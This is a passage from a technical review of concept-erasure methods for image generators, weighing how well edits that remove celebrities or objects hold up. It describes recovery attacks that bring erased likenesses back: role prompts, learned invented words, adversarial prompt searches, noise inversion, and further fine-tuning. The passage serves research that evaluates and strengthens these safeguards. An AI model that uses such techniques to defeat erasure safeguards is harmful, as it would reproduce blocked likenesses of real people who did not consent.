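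The descriptions work much better for everyday objects. Unedited Stable Diffusion v1.4 draws the right object in 76.8% of pictures made from long descriptions, perhaps because a phrase such as "a wagging tail" describes something visible. After MACE has erased an object, the classifier finds it in 1.4% of pictures made from its name but 29.5% of those made from long descriptions. Even allowing for the classifier's mistakes on edited models, this is good evidence that erased objects can return when a prompt describes them. EMMA provides no comparable evidence about whether erased celebrities return.

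### Roles and titles

A film role is often a better clue than a description, because captions on film stills tend to name the character. *RealEra* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2024) tested five celebrities this way, with one prompt each. Its method, also called RealEra, makes small random changes to the vector for the name and redirects the altered vectors as well, to try to catch related words. The table gives recognition rates for the role or title.

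| Person | Prompt | Unedited | Ablating Concepts | MACE | RealEra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jennifer Lawrence | Katniss Everdeen in *The Hunger Games* | 82.1% | 48.2% | 26.0% | 11.6% |
| Elon Musk | Founder of SpaceX and OpenAI | 43.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tom Cruise | Ethan Hunt in *Mission Impossible* | 20.7% | 5.0% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Leonardo DiCaprio | Jack in *Titanic* | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
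| Mariah Carey | "Songbird Supreme" | 0.7% | 0% | 2.2% | 0% |

The prompts for DiCaprio and Carey test almost nothing. This would have been hard to guess for DiCaprio, since Jack in *Titanic* is one of the best-known roles in cinema. Researchers have to run the unedited model to find out whether a prompt makes the celebrity appear.

These two prompts nevertheless count towards the published scores. Liu and colleagues take the harmonic mean of three quantities: how rarely the name produces the target, how well the model still generates other celebrities, and how rarely the role or title produces the target. For Carey, the unedited model would already score 99.3% on the third.

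The Katniss prompt is the most informative. When prompted with Lawrence's name, the model edited with Ablating Concepts never produced a face that GCD recognised as hers, but when prompted with the role, it did so in nearly half the pictures. For MACE, the rates were 0.5% with the name and 26.0% with the role. These results show the same problem as the invented *Harbour Nine* case, but with a real actress.

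UCE reduced the rate for Katniss to 0% and ESD reduced it to 1.5%, but both damaged the model's pictures of other people. The retention rate fell from 97.4% before editing to 76.8% with UCE and 49.6% with ESD. Part of the reduction for Katniss may therefore reflect general damage to the model.

Five prompts are far too few to rank the methods. Liu and colleagues also seem to have left some pictures out of their rates, as Lu and colleagues appear to have done for MACE. Liu's team generated 200 portraits of each target, but the unedited model's 97.49% for Tom Cruise would mean 194.98 recognised pictures, which is not a whole number. If they left out pictures without a detected face, a picture of Katniss without one would count as neither a success nor a failure.

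### Two people in one picture

Another kind of prompt asks for two celebrities together, one erased and one not. A good edit removes the target and leaves the other person intact. In *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) ran this test on ten methods, including their own, NLCE. They erased Anna Kendrick, Elon Musk and Bill Clinton in turn, and paired each with randomly chosen celebrities in 150 pictures. The table gives the range across the three targets for six of the methods.

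| Method | Target recognised | Other person recognised |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 0–0.7% | 14.7–39.3% |
| ESD-x | 0.7–26.7% | 46.0–61.3% |
| UCE | 0–2.0% | 56.7–58.7% |
| MACE | 0–10.0% | 65.3–78.0% |
| GLoCE | 0–1.3% | 94.7–95.3% |
| NLCE | 0–1.3% | 93.3–96.7% |

This test exposes damage that single portraits can miss. ESD-u almost never draws the target, but it usually loses the other person too, so its low recognition rate is much less impressive than it looks. A second name may also weaken an erasure. GCD recognised Musk in 26.7% of the pictures from ESD-x in this test, but in none of ESD's single portraits in Liu and colleagues' study. The two teams may have trained ESD differently, which could also explain the difference.

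The results table has no row for the unedited model, which is a real gap because image models often blend two people or leave one out even without an edit. Shi and colleagues say that the GLoCE paper dealt with this by keeping only prompts for which GCD had recognised both people with at least 99% confidence before the edit. This is a strict and sensible form of the baseline rule, but Shi and colleagues don't make clear whether they applied it. Without that filter, readers can't tell how much of the loss of the other person under UCE is due to the edit.

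The scoring also can't show what replaced the target. A model that draws only the other celebrity scores as well as one that draws her next to a stranger. The prompt asks for two people, so counting the faces would distinguish the two cases.

### Prompts that hide the face

Some prompts hide the face, so a face recogniser can't identify the person. They might ask for Marchbank from behind, her hands on a piano, her silhouette in a doorway, or Marchbank in a fencing mask. For these prompts, GCD's recognition rate would be close to zero before and after the edit, so any method would appear to succeed, even one that changes nothing.

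EMMA, HUB, RealEra and the NLCE paper all use GCD to test celebrity erasure, and none of them has a set of prompts designed to hide the face, though another benchmark may. HUB's varied prompts could hide a face by accident. For example, one puts Ariana Grande in a wedding dress with a lace veil. Under GCD scoring, a hidden face can only make an edit look better.

A fair version would need a judge that looks at the whole image, such as the fans in the previous section's masked-head test, who try to tell Marchbank from other red-haired actresses. The prompt shouldn't mention her detective's coat or the quay, because any model could then draw them from the words alone.

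Let g be the share of neutral pictures, made with "a red-haired woman" in place of her name, that fans attribute to Marchbank. Let b and a be the shares for her name before and after the edit. The share of her identity that survives is then roughly

(a − g) / (b − g)

If fans choose her for 60% of the unedited model's pictures, 30% of the edited model's and 20% of the neutral ones, the result is (30 − 20) / (60 − 20), or a quarter. If they choose her no more often for the unedited model's pictures than for the neutral ones, the original model never showed anything distinctive about her from behind, and the researcher should discard the prompt.

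Software might be able to replace the fans. HUB has no ready-made classifier for cartoon characters and art styles, so Moon and colleagues use a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images. They show it three pictures that the unedited model made from the same prompt and ask whether the edited model's picture shows the same character or style. If none of the three clearly shows the target, the vision-language model rejects the comparison instead of recording a success, which builds the baseline rule into the judging.

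The main version of this judge was right about 83% of the time on Disney characters, which are much easier to tell apart than women seen from behind. It might also match two pictures only because both show a woman on a quay. Researchers would have to test it on pictures of other actresses in the same pose before trusting its results for Marchbank.

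## Can the likeness be recovered from a model that passes the face test?

An edited model that draws a stranger for every prompt in a face test may still retain what it learned about the erased face. Researchers check this with recovery tests, in which they search, without changing the model's weights, for another input that produces the likeness. If they find one, the edit probably hid the face rather than removing it, unless the input itself supplied the likeness. An input is much more likely to do that if it consists of thousands of numbers computed from the person's photograph than if it is a few words.

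### An invented word

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models*, ran an early recovery test called Concept Inversion. They used each of seven erasure methods from 2023 to erase Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie from Stable Diffusion v1.4. Then they froze the edited model and had a program tune a single word vector to match a small set of photographs of the actor, which in effect gave the model an invented word for him or her. They ran GCD on 500 pictures made with the actor's real name and 500 made with the invented word. The table shows averages for the two actors.

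| Method | Recognised from the name | Recognised from the invented word |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 90.9% | not reported |
| UCE | 0.0% | 62.3% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.3% | 47.0% |
| ESD | 0.4% | 60.7% |
| Ablating Concepts | 1.9% | 76.6% |
| Selective Amnesia | 4.8% | 67.1% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 5.0% | 72.3% |
| Negative Prompt | 44.7% | 73.2% |

Across all seven methods, average recognition rises from 8.2% with the name to 65.6% with the invented word. The paper's summary reports a rise from 12.5% to 67.1%, but covers only four of the methods. UCE scores perfectly on the name, yet the invented word produces a recognisable actor in more than six pictures out of ten. The table has no figure for an invented word in the unedited model, so we can't tell how much of the remaining gap to 90.9% is due to the edits.

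These figures may overstate how much of Pitt's likeness the model retains. Concept Inversion adapts Textual Inversion, which uses a few pictures to learn a word vector that lets a frozen image model depict something of the user's own. Because a word vector can carry new information, some of the likeness may have come from the photographs.

Pham and colleagues noticed this problem and ran two checks. First they tried Textual Inversion on film characters, two of them common in the training data (Sonic and Miles Morales) and two rare or absent. Then they trained two small models on handwritten digits, leaving the zeros out of one. Both times, the technique worked much worse for subjects that were rare in the training data or missing from it. This is good evidence that an invented word can't supply everything by itself. But they reported sample pictures rather than recognition rates, and neither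 check used a real person's face. The evidence probably applies less well to faces, because a model trained on millions of them can assemble an unfamiliar one from familiar parts.

### Ten celebrities and six methods

In 2026 Farashah and colleagues compared six newer and older methods under the same conditions. They used each method to erase the same ten celebrities, then ran two tests that search for prompts to recover the likeness. They scored UnlearnDiff, which uses the edited model's weights to guide its search, on 50 pictures, and Ring-A-Bell on 250 pictures made from 50 hostile prompts. The table shows the results beside the face ratios from ordinary prompts.

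| Method | Face ratio, ordinary prompts | Recovered by UnlearnDiff | Recovered by Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 66.0–73.6% | 92% | 16.0% |
| UCE | above 98% | 76% | 8.4% |
| GLoCE | above 98% | 38% | 14.0% |
| DES | 75.2% | 6% | 1.2% |
| AdvUnlearn | 82.8% (five people erased) | 6% | 0.0% |
| TEA | at least 96.8% | 4% | 0.8% |

All the recovery figures are for models with ten people erased. So are the face ratios, except AdvUnlearn's, which Farashah and colleagues report only for one and five people. DES is therefore the safer example of a method that loses faces and still resists recovery.

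Among the methods that often leave out the face, ESD is easy to reverse and DES is hard. The same split appears among methods that nearly always draw a face, where UCE is easy to reverse and TEA is hard. A missing face therefore doesn't show whether the model still retains the person's likeness.

The ESD row also helps show whether the model can still draw a person when ordinary prompts produce no face, which the face ratio alone couldn't settle. At least 26% of ESD's pictures from ordinary prompts had no face, or about 13 in 50. The UnlearnDiff search failed on only 4 of its 50. If those 50 were typical, and if GCD used the same test of success as elsewhere in the paper, the search turned at least 9 faceless cases into recognisable portraits of the target. So ESD could still draw these people, even where ordinary prompts produced no face.

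Missing faces may also make DES look more robust than it is, because a search that brought back Marchbank's hair, build and coat on a figure with a smeared face would count as a failure. This is hard to check directly, since the published face ratios cover only ordinary prompts. But if three quarters of the pictures from the DES search contained a face, as with ordinary prompts, the recovery rate among those would be about 8% instead of 6%, still far below UCE's 76%.

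A better explanation is where each method makes its edit. AdvUnlearn, DES and TEA change the text encoder, which both searches have to pass through. ESD, UCE and GLoCE change the image network and leave the encoder unchanged, so a search can look for wording whose vectors avoid the edited responses.

This makes TEA a useful check on the test, because its image network is untouched and retains everything it learned about the ten celebrities. Yet UnlearnDiff recovered only 2 pictures in 50. A low recovery rate can therefore mean that the search couldn't get past the encoder, even though the image network still contains the likeness. Farashah and colleagues don't claim otherwise, since they limit their threat model to people who interact with the model through its inputs.

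Small differences in the table mean little. UnlearnDiff recovered the likeness in one more picture from AdvUnlearn and from DES than from TEA. GLoCE and ESD have nearly the same result under Ring-A-Bell but differ by 54 points under UnlearnDiff.

### Starting from the noise

With a common type of sampler, the same starting noise, prompt and weights always give the same picture. Researchers can therefore work backwards from an existing picture to noise that would produce it, a method called diffusion inversion. People ordinarily use it to edit their own photographs, but researchers can also use it to test whether a model can still produce Marchbank's face without relying on her name.

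Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, applied it to nine erasure methods. Their six concepts were nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and a fish called the tench, with no celebrities. They kept the inversion technique the same, varied the edited model, and compared each reconstruction with the picture they had started from. Their measure was the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

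PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(M² / average squared difference between pixels)

where M is the largest possible pixel value. A higher figure means a closer copy, and they count 25 decibels or more as high quality.

The edits made almost no difference. For churches, the edited models scored between 28.71 and 28.76 decibels, and the original scored 28.71. A classifier found a church in 96% of the reconstructions from each of these models. For the tench, seven edited models and the original all scored 31.41 decibels.

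Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that the models still contained the erased concept. But the figures are suspiciously similar. If the reconstructions depended on what each model had retained about tench, seven different edits should have affected their quality by different amounts. The program that compresses and expands the picture may set the limit on quality, and what the image network has retained may hardly affect it.

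*M-ErasureBench* (2025) reports similar results. When the tester had access to the edited model's weights, recovery from the starting noise with an empty prompt reproduced the erased concept more than 92% of the time for every erasure method.

In *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to celebrities. They also use an empty prompt, which avoids the text route that erasure methods defend. Ordinary inversion accumulates small errors without a prompt to guide it, so their method corrects them along the way. They erased Taylor Swift, Elon Musk and Adam Lambert with ESD and with STEREO, a 2025 method designed to withstand hostile prompts. They used 50 target pictures of each person and counted a recovery only if GCD found a face and ranked the right name first.

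| Test | Swift, ESD | Musk, ESD | Lambert, ESD | Swift, STEREO | Musk, STEREO | Lambert, STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 12% | 6% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| UnlearnDiff | 98% | 100% | 92% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TINA+ | 96% | 98% | 94% | 94% | 46% | 64% |

Three more text-based tests also recovered nobody from STEREO. But TINA+ produced recognisable pictures of all three people, who would have seemed thoroughly erased if judged by text-based tests alone.

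The pattern holds beyond celebrities. After AdvUnlearn erased nudity, UnlearnDiff recovered it 23% of the time and TINA+ 92% of the time. After STEREO erased the tench, Concept Inversion recovered it in 2% of cases and TINA+ in 66%. Xiang and colleagues also used ESD to erase parachutes from PixArt, a model with a newer, transformer-based design. Ordinary prompts then produced no parachutes, but TINA+ recovered 42 out of 50.

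### When the noise contains the picture

The main objection to this evidence is that a good generator can reconstruct almost any photograph, including one of a stranger. Editing personal photos by inversion depends on this ability. Recovering Marchbank's portrait from a model that was given the same portrait may therefore be little evidence that the model retains her likeness.

The amount of information an attack supplies shows how serious the recovery of a likeness is. A prompt search supplies a few words, and Concept Inversion supplies several hundred numbers. The starting noise in Stable Diffusion v1.4 consists of 16,384 numbers, as many as the compressed picture, so it has room for the whole portrait.

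Xiang and colleagues tested the objection in its most extreme form. They replaced the image network with one that had random weights and had therefore learned nothing, then ran the same 50 pictures of Taylor Swift through several kinds of inversion.

| Kind of inversion | GCD recognises Swift from the untrained network |
|---|---|
| Standard | 86% |
| TINA, their earlier version | 88% |
| TINA with a better starting point | 60% |
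| TINA+ | 0% |

An untrained network produced a recognisable reconstruction of Taylor Swift in 44 cases out of 50. Its estimates were meaningless, but inversion used them to turn the image into noise, and generation used them to reverse those steps. These results undermine any claim that a model has retained a likeness if the only evidence is a recognisable reconstruction, including claims based on the original TINA.

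TINA+ adds a check on the path between picture and noise. As a picture turns into noise, the squares of its numbers should add up to roughly

s × ‖z₀‖² + (1 − s) × D

where z₀ is the compressed picture, D is 16,384, and s falls from 1 to nearly 0 as the noise takes over. On the untrained network the total dropped far below this, so the supposed noise was probably little more than a faint copy of the portrait. TINA+ penalises paths that do this, and the false recoveries disappeared.

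That rules out one kind of false recovery, but not the kind in the original objection, because a trained network differs from an untrained one in far more than what it has learned about Taylor Swift. The trained network has also learned what skin, eyes and jawlines look like, so it might turn a stranger's portrait into ordinary noise and back again without breaking the rule.

### What likelihood adds

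Rusanovsky and colleagues had tried to meet the objection in another way. They argue that a model which has forgotten churches might still reproduce one, but only from noise so unusual that it would practically never come up. They therefore measured how likely each recovered noise was, and compared it with noise recovered from everyday photographs:

relative distance = (distance of the erased concept's noise from typical noise) / (distance of the everyday photographs' noise from typical noise)

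A value near 1 means the erased concept is no more unusual than anything else, and successful forgetting should give a high value. The highest was 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD, but the original model, with nothing erased, scored 2.17 on the same pictures. For churches, ESD scored 2.00 and the original model scored 2.06.

The ratio can also hide damage. When EraseDiff, another erasure method, removed nudity, the noise for that concept moved more than five times further from typical noise than before. The noise for everyday photographs moved nearly fourteen times further, so the ratio fell from 1.37 to 0.54, which made the concept look easier to reach.

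The measure does detect some failed reconstructions. Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a picture of a church into small squares, shuffled them and inverted the result. The recovered noise was six or seven standard deviations less likely than typical noise, and the reconstruction was poor, at about 15 decibels. The test can therefore distinguish a natural picture from a scrambled one, but this doesn't show that it can distinguish the erased person's portrait from a stranger's, since both are natural pictures.

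There is a deeper difficulty with likelihood, which is clear from the formula. For a list of numbers z, the negative log-likelihood under the standard bell curve is

a constant + ½‖z‖²

The likelihood of a starting point depends only on the overall size of its numbers, not on how they are arranged. Somebody could multiply every number in Marchbank's compressed portrait by the same factor until the total matched that of real noise, and get a "likely" starting point with her face plainly in it. TINA+ checks the same total, but along the whole path.

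The noise that inversion finds can also be likely even if the model rarely draws Marchbank. Imagine a model whose starting noise is a single number from a bell curve centred on 0. Before the edit, it draws her whenever the number falls between −0.1 and 0.1, or about 8% of the time. Afterwards it draws her only when the number falls between −0.0001 and 0.0001, about once in 12,500 pictures, which is a thousand times less often. Inversion would still find a number close to 0, the most likely value, so the likelihood score would barely change.

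For each of five pictures per concept, Rusanovsky and colleagues found at least ten widely separated noises that produced it, so the erased concept doesn't depend on one isolated starting point. But each search targeted a particular picture, and the original model gave similar results. How often the edited models would produce the concept from fresh noise remains unknown.

### People the model never saw

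To separate memory from reconstruction, researchers need to run the same test on people who were not in the training data, such as volunteers who have no photographs online and were photographed after the model's training finished. If the edited model reproduces them as well as it reproduces Marchbank, the test can't detect memory of her. If it reproduces her much better, it has probably kept something about her in particular.

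Let t be the recovery rate for Marchbank from the edited model, o her rate from the original, and s the rate for strangers, assuming that strangers come out equally well from both. As with prompts that hide the face, the share of the original's advantage that survives is roughly

(t − s) / (o − s)

Suppose t is 94%, as it was for Swift under STEREO, and o is 96%. If strangers are recovered 10% of the time, the result is 84/86, meaning almost all of the likeness survives. If strangers are recovered 90% of the time, the result is 4/6, but the four points in the numerator are only two pictures out of 50, so the same 94% would be almost no evidence that the likeness survived.

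The comparison also has to use the same kind of target pictures and the same measure of likeness for both groups. Xiang and colleagues generated their target pictures with the original model and selected them with GCD. The original model can't draw a stranger, so both groups would need real photographs with similar poses and lighting. GCD has no label for strangers, so a face-similarity score would have to replace it, with the same cut-off for everyone.

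None of these studies includes this control. TINA+ comes closest among the tests that start from noise, but it has the untrained network and no unseen person. Its celebrity results also omit the unedited model, so both o and s are missing. Musk's 46% under STEREO, against 98% under ESD, suggests that an edit can interfere with reconstruction, but without results for strangers we can't tell whether STEREO damaged Musk's likeness or faces in general. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* uses a scrambled church and everyday photographs, but doesn't compare a concept the model had learned with a similar one it hadn't. Concept Inversion did make that comparison, but with cartoon figures and digits.

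Two other studies use related controls. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) tries to revive an erased concept with a signal taken from a different one, such as using a truck's signal to revive another object. This checks whether any signal of the same size would work as well. Lu and colleagues, whose wider set of tests distinguishes avoiding a concept from destroying it, invert an alternative concept in both the original and the edited model. These controls show whether a recovery is specific to the target, but a stranger's face would still be needed to show whether it depends on memory.

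Farashah and colleagues don't test unseen people either, but that control matters less for their results. A short string of words can't describe a face in detail, so when UnlearnDiff recovers a recognisable celebrity from a model erased with UCE or ESD, most of the detail must come from the model. The search could still find words that produce a lookalike, whom GCD then labels as the target. Researchers could easily check this by running the same search on people in GCD's list whom Stable Diffusion can barely draw, such as those Wei and colleagues left out of EMMA. This would show how often the search produces a celebrity whom the model could barely draw even before erasure.

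## Does the likeness come back after further training or from a photograph?

The recovery tests described so far did not change the edited model's weights. But people who download an image model often train it further, perhaps to add a drawing style or improve its portraits, and this fine-tuning can accidentally undo an erasure. Other users give the generator a photograph instead of a name, and it copies the face from the photograph.

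### Training on other celebrities

Suriyakumar and colleagues used seven methods to erase MACE's list of 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion v1.4. They then fine-tuned each edited model for 1,000 steps on 250 pictures of ten celebrities not on the list, including Kristen Stewart and Jimmy Carter. After fine-tuning, they ran GCD on pictures made from the 100 erased names.

SalUn and SHS find the weights that matter most for the target and retrain them. SDD works much like ESD, but trains the model to respond to the name as it would to an empty prompt.

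| Method | Recognition rate after erasure | After training on other people |
|---|---|---|
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% |
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% |
| SHS | 7.5% | 89.3% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% |

SDD and SalUn had not erased these people very well before the extra training, so their results are less surprising. EraseDiff's result is more striking, because GCD had recognised nobody before the extra training and then recognised the right person in more than two thirds of the pictures. The portrait of Jennifer Aniston that reappeared came from a model edited with MACE, which showed a smaller but still large effect.

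When Farashah and colleagues erased up to ten people with ESD, between a quarter and a third of the pictures had no detectable face. After the further training on other people, GCD recognised the erased person in 95% of ESD's pictures. If Suriyakumar and colleagues counted pictures without a face as failures, at least 95% of the pictures contained a face, and the training would have restored the missing faces along with the identities.

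After MACE had erased ten people, only 20 steps of further training brought back some of their likenesses. The more people ESD had erased, the more strongly their likenesses returned, but the number erased made no clear difference for the other six methods. Results were similar for the three methods tested on Stable Diffusion v2.1, where ESD went from 29.1% to 92.9%, SDD from 80.4% to 93.4% and UCE from 0.2% to 0.4%.

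*The Illusion of Unlearning* (George, Dasaraju and colleagues, 2025) also reports that erased concepts return after fine-tuning, even when the training prompts are general or unrelated to the concept.

### Where the face comes from

The model can't have learned Jennifer Aniston's face from pictures of Kristen Stewart, and chance matches by GCD can't explain a recognition rate of 39%, let alone 95%. These results are therefore strong evidence that the erasure concealed the likeness rather than removing it.

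A toy model shows how training on one person can bring back another. Suppose the strength of Odile Marchbank's features in a picture is s × m, where m is what the model learned about her and s is a setting the model uses for every celebrity. Originally s is 1 and m is 10. An edit that lowers s to 0.1 reduces the strength of her features to 1, and her likeness disappears. The edit also weakens every other celebrity's features, so training on pictures of other celebrities pushes s back towards 1, which brings the strength of her features back towards 10. If the edit had set m to 0 instead, her features would have stayed at 0 after the same training. Real edits are more selective, but they also change weights that the model uses for many people.

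Two details of the experiment may have made revival more likely than it would be in everyday use. The 250 training pictures were generated, presumably by the original Stable Diffusion, and training on them might bring an edited copy closer to the original model than training on ordinary photographs would. The training captions also used the same five templates as the test, such as "A portrait of" followed by a name, so training may have repaired the model's response to the words used in the test. Neither detail explains how the model could draw Aniston's face if the edit had removed it.

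Suriyakumar and colleagues explain revival with a simplified model in which the prediction is a matrix, W, multiplied by the noisy picture. They treat the erased concept as a set of directions and ask how strongly fine-tuning pushes W in those directions. They derive

push into the erased directions ≥ 2√(1 − α) × √γ

resulting change in W ≥ 2√(1 − α) × √γ / (αλ + 1 − α)

Here 1 − α is the share of noise in the picture, γ measures how much the fine-tuning directions overlap with the erased ones, and λ is the largest variance of the new training pictures in the erased directions. The second formula implies that even a small push can change W a lot if the new pictures vary little in those directions.

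They conclude that any overlap makes some revival inevitable. The formula doesn't quite support this, because γ is the smallest overlap of any fine-tuning direction. If even one of those directions is at right angles to everything erased, γ is 0 and neither formula guarantees any change. The proof also assumes that W has nothing left in the erased directions. It therefore shows that training changes the weights there, but not why the changed model draws Aniston in particular, which would require some trace of her to survive the edit.

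### Why UCE resists

After erasure with UCE, the likeness hardly came back, even when Suriyakumar and colleagues retrained all of the model's weights. They suggest that this is because UCE maps the name directly to a broader concept such as "a person", whereas MACE suppresses the name partly through training, which later training can reverse. In the toy model, UCE gives Marchbank's name a new meaning and leaves the shared setting s mostly unchanged, so training on pictures of other celebrities does little to restore the old meaning.

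But this doesn't mean that UCE removed anyone, because invented words and prompt searches still produced recognisable celebrities in most pictures from UCE models. A revival test can show that a model has kept a likeness, but a model that passes may still have a likeness that this kind of training doesn't bring back.

### Relearning from the target's own photographs

A more direct way to bring a person back is to train the edited model on pictures of them. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) did this with ten objects, using a popular customisation technique called DreamBooth. DreamBooth trains the model to link a rare, nearly meaningless word to a few pictures of a subject. It also trains on pictures of the broader category so that the model doesn't forget what other members look like. They then used an image classifier to check whether the erased object had returned.

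| Model | ESD | UCE |
|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| After erasure | 0.5% | 11.2% |
| After 500 steps of DreamBooth | 47.0% | 58.3% |

Liu and Zhang conclude that the edits suppressed the objects without eliminating them. These figures are weak evidence for that, because people use DreamBooth to teach models things that weren't in their training data, such as the user's own dog. A model that had completely lost the concept of a French horn might also learn it from a handful of pictures. The experiment has no comparison with an object that was new to the model.

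They also tried training without pictures, which ought to be more informative. This method runs ESD in reverse, amplifying the name's contribution to the prediction instead of subtracting it. For objects erased with ESD, recognition rose to 76.7%, slightly above the original model's rate. Liu and Zhang say the method uses signals within the erased model, but that is hard to reconcile with how ESD works. If ESD has reached its target, the word "church" now steers the picture away from churches, and amplifying its contribution should make them even less likely. The recovery would make more sense if the original model supplied the predictions, because the training would then only be copying churches back from it.

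The speed of relearning could be more informative than whether it succeeds. A model that has kept part of what it learned about Marchbank should need less training to draw her again than to learn a stranger. If an edited model relearns her in 20 steps but also learns an unknown actress in 20 steps, the speed is not evidence that it kept anything about Marchbank.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Reminiscence Attack on Residuals*, taught Stable Diffusion v1.5 two people from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, and then erased one of them with several methods. For comparison, they retrained a model without that person. They then fine-tuned every model on four photographs of the erased person under a random new name, such as "Emily", and counted the training steps until the generated face reached a similarity of 0.70 to the real one. Their own erasure method, OUR, changes the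 network's internal response to the target's pictures until it has as little as possible in common with the old response, then retrains on the data to be kept.

| Model | Similarity under the old name, before relearning | Steps to reach 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the person | 0.13 | 65 |
| SalUn | 0.49 | 20 |
| SFRon | 0.50 | 40 |
| Meta-Unlearning | 0.37 | 45 |
| SalUn combined with OUR | 0.26 | 70 |
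| OUR | 0.16 | 75 |

SalUn's model relearned the face in less than a third of the steps the retrained model needed, while OUR was about as slow as the retrained model. This suggests that SalUn failed to remove much of what the model had learned about the face. A search for hostile prompts failed to recover the person from any of these models within 100 steps, so the relearning test revealed a difference that the prompt search missed.

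SalUn probably needed fewer steps partly because its pictures still resembled the person fairly closely before relearning began, as the first column shows. The published starting and ending similarities give a gain of about 0.014 per step for SalUn and about 0.009 for the retrained model, a much smaller difference than the one in the step counts. This comparison is rough because the starting similarity was measured with the old name, while relearning used a new one.

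The retrained model is also an imperfect substitute for one that was never trained on the person. Stable Diffusion v1.5 may have learned these celebrities' faces from its original training data, before Xiao and colleagues trained it further. And a person added by brief fine-tuning may be easier to erase than one the model learned from thousands of web photographs. A stricter test would use people absent from the model's training data, as with reconstruction from noise, and match them with the erased celebrities on starting similarity and on the number and quality of photographs.

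### Generators that start from a photograph

Some generators can produce a particular person's face from a photograph without any further training. Arc2Face uses a recogniser called ArcFace to turn the photograph into a face embedding of 512 numbers. The embedding then replaces one word in a fixed prompt, roughly "photo of a [face] person". The prompt contains no name to erase, so a developer who wants to block someone has to change how the model responds to that person's embedding.

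*PIU* does this by redirecting the target's embedding to another person's, the anchor. Its training target resembles ESD's, with the anchor in place of the empty prompt:

ε̂₀(z, a) − η[ε̂₀(z, f) − ε̂₀(z, a)]

where f is the target's embedding, a the anchor's, and ε̂₀ the original model's prediction. A second term keeps the model's responses to other people close to the original. The training also uses random blends of the embeddings from several photographs of the target, so that the edit covers new photographs of her as well.

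This anchor should avoid the problem of missing faces. In the earlier example with invented numbers, Marchbank's name pushed towards showing any face with strength 4 and towards her own features with strength 3. If the anchor pushes towards a face with strength 4 but not towards her features, and η is 1, the target is 4 − (4 − 4) = 4 for showing any face and 0 − (3 − 0) = −3 for her features. These targets steer the model away from Marchbank's features but still towards a face, whereas ESD steered it away from both.

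PIU picks an anchor whose ArcFace similarity to the target is about 0.2. In the portraits used for the experiments, a picture's closest match typically scored about 0.8 if it showed the same person and 0.25 if it showed someone else. The anchor is therefore a different person, but not an especially dissimilar one. A more similar anchor would change the pictures too little, and a very dissimilar one could distort them.

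The experiments erased 50 people, each from a fresh copy of Arc2Face, and compared PIU with three other methods. Of these, WID was also designed for generators like Arc2Face, and SISS is meant to remove the influence of particular training pictures.

| Method | Similarity to the erased person | Similarity for other people |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited Arc2Face | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| SISS | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| UCE | 0.59 | 0.70 |
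| WID | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| PIU | 0.31 | 0.72 |

PIU was the only method that greatly reduced the target's likeness while keeping other people recognisable. The face quality score barely changed, from 0.76 to 0.75, so the model was still producing usable faces. UCE did poorly here despite its near-perfect results with names. Its similarity score of 0.59 is close to the level above which two pictures in this collection almost always show the same person.

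Redirecting to the anchor was not enough by itself. In a smaller experiment with ten people, similarity was 0.56 with redirection alone (η = 0) and fell to 0.30 when the training also pushed away from the target.

ArcFace supplied the embeddings, helped choose the anchor and scored the results in this table. An edit could stop ArcFace from recognising a face that other recognisers, or people, would still identify, so the experiment repeated the scoring with a different recogniser, AdaFace. PIU again scored 0.31 for erased people and 0.71 for others, so its success doesn't depend on using ArcFace to score it. AdaFace is also a face recogniser, though, and might share some of ArcFace's weaknesses. Useful further checks would be to ask people who know the targets and to search for slightly altered embeddings that bring the face back.

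*LEGATO* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tackles a similar problem in an older kind of generator, a generative adversarial network (GAN), which produces a face in one pass instead of by gradual denoising. A separate program converts a single photograph of the target into a code that the generator can use to reproduce her face. LEGATO trains the generator to produce a different face from that code and similar ones. PIU chooses a real person as the replacement, while LEGATO computes a replacement face by starting from the average face and moving directly away from the target.

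LEGATO leaves the original generator unchanged and adds small trainable modules between its layers. Each module changes the signal in four small steps:

new signal = old signal + step size × f(old signal)

where f is a small trained network. Chen and colleagues found that a step size of 0.4 gave the best balance between erasing the target and preserving other faces.

In LEGATO's test on people outside the generator's training set, the faces drawn before and after the edit had a similarity of 0.00 for the photograph used in the edit and 0.18 for other photographs of the same person. An earlier method, GUIDE, scored 0.02 and 0.23. LEGATO used one recogniser, ArcFace, to guide the training and another, CurricularFace, to grade the results, which separates training from grading more cleanly than PIU's main test does.

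These figures aren't directly comparable with PIU's, because PIU measures similarity to the real person and LEGATO measures similarity to the original model's reconstruction of her. LEGATO is also designed to conceal the likeness. It keeps all the original weights, so anyone with the files can recover the old generator by removing the added modules.

### What is left of the value of erasing a name?

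In July 2026, Meta withdrew a feature that made images from public Instagram accounts. Withdrawing it could protect the people behind those accounts, but erasing their names from a model would have done little for most of them. Verma and colleagues estimated that Stable Diffusion needs several hundred captioned photographs to learn a face, far more than most people have in its training data. A tool that takes the face from the account's own pictures can reproduce it even if the model never learned the person's name.

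An edit like PIU can still help, but it works more like a blocklist than forgetting. The developer needs photographs of each person to be blocked, including people who were not in the training data. The edit might also block a twin or close lookalike, whose embedding would be very similar.

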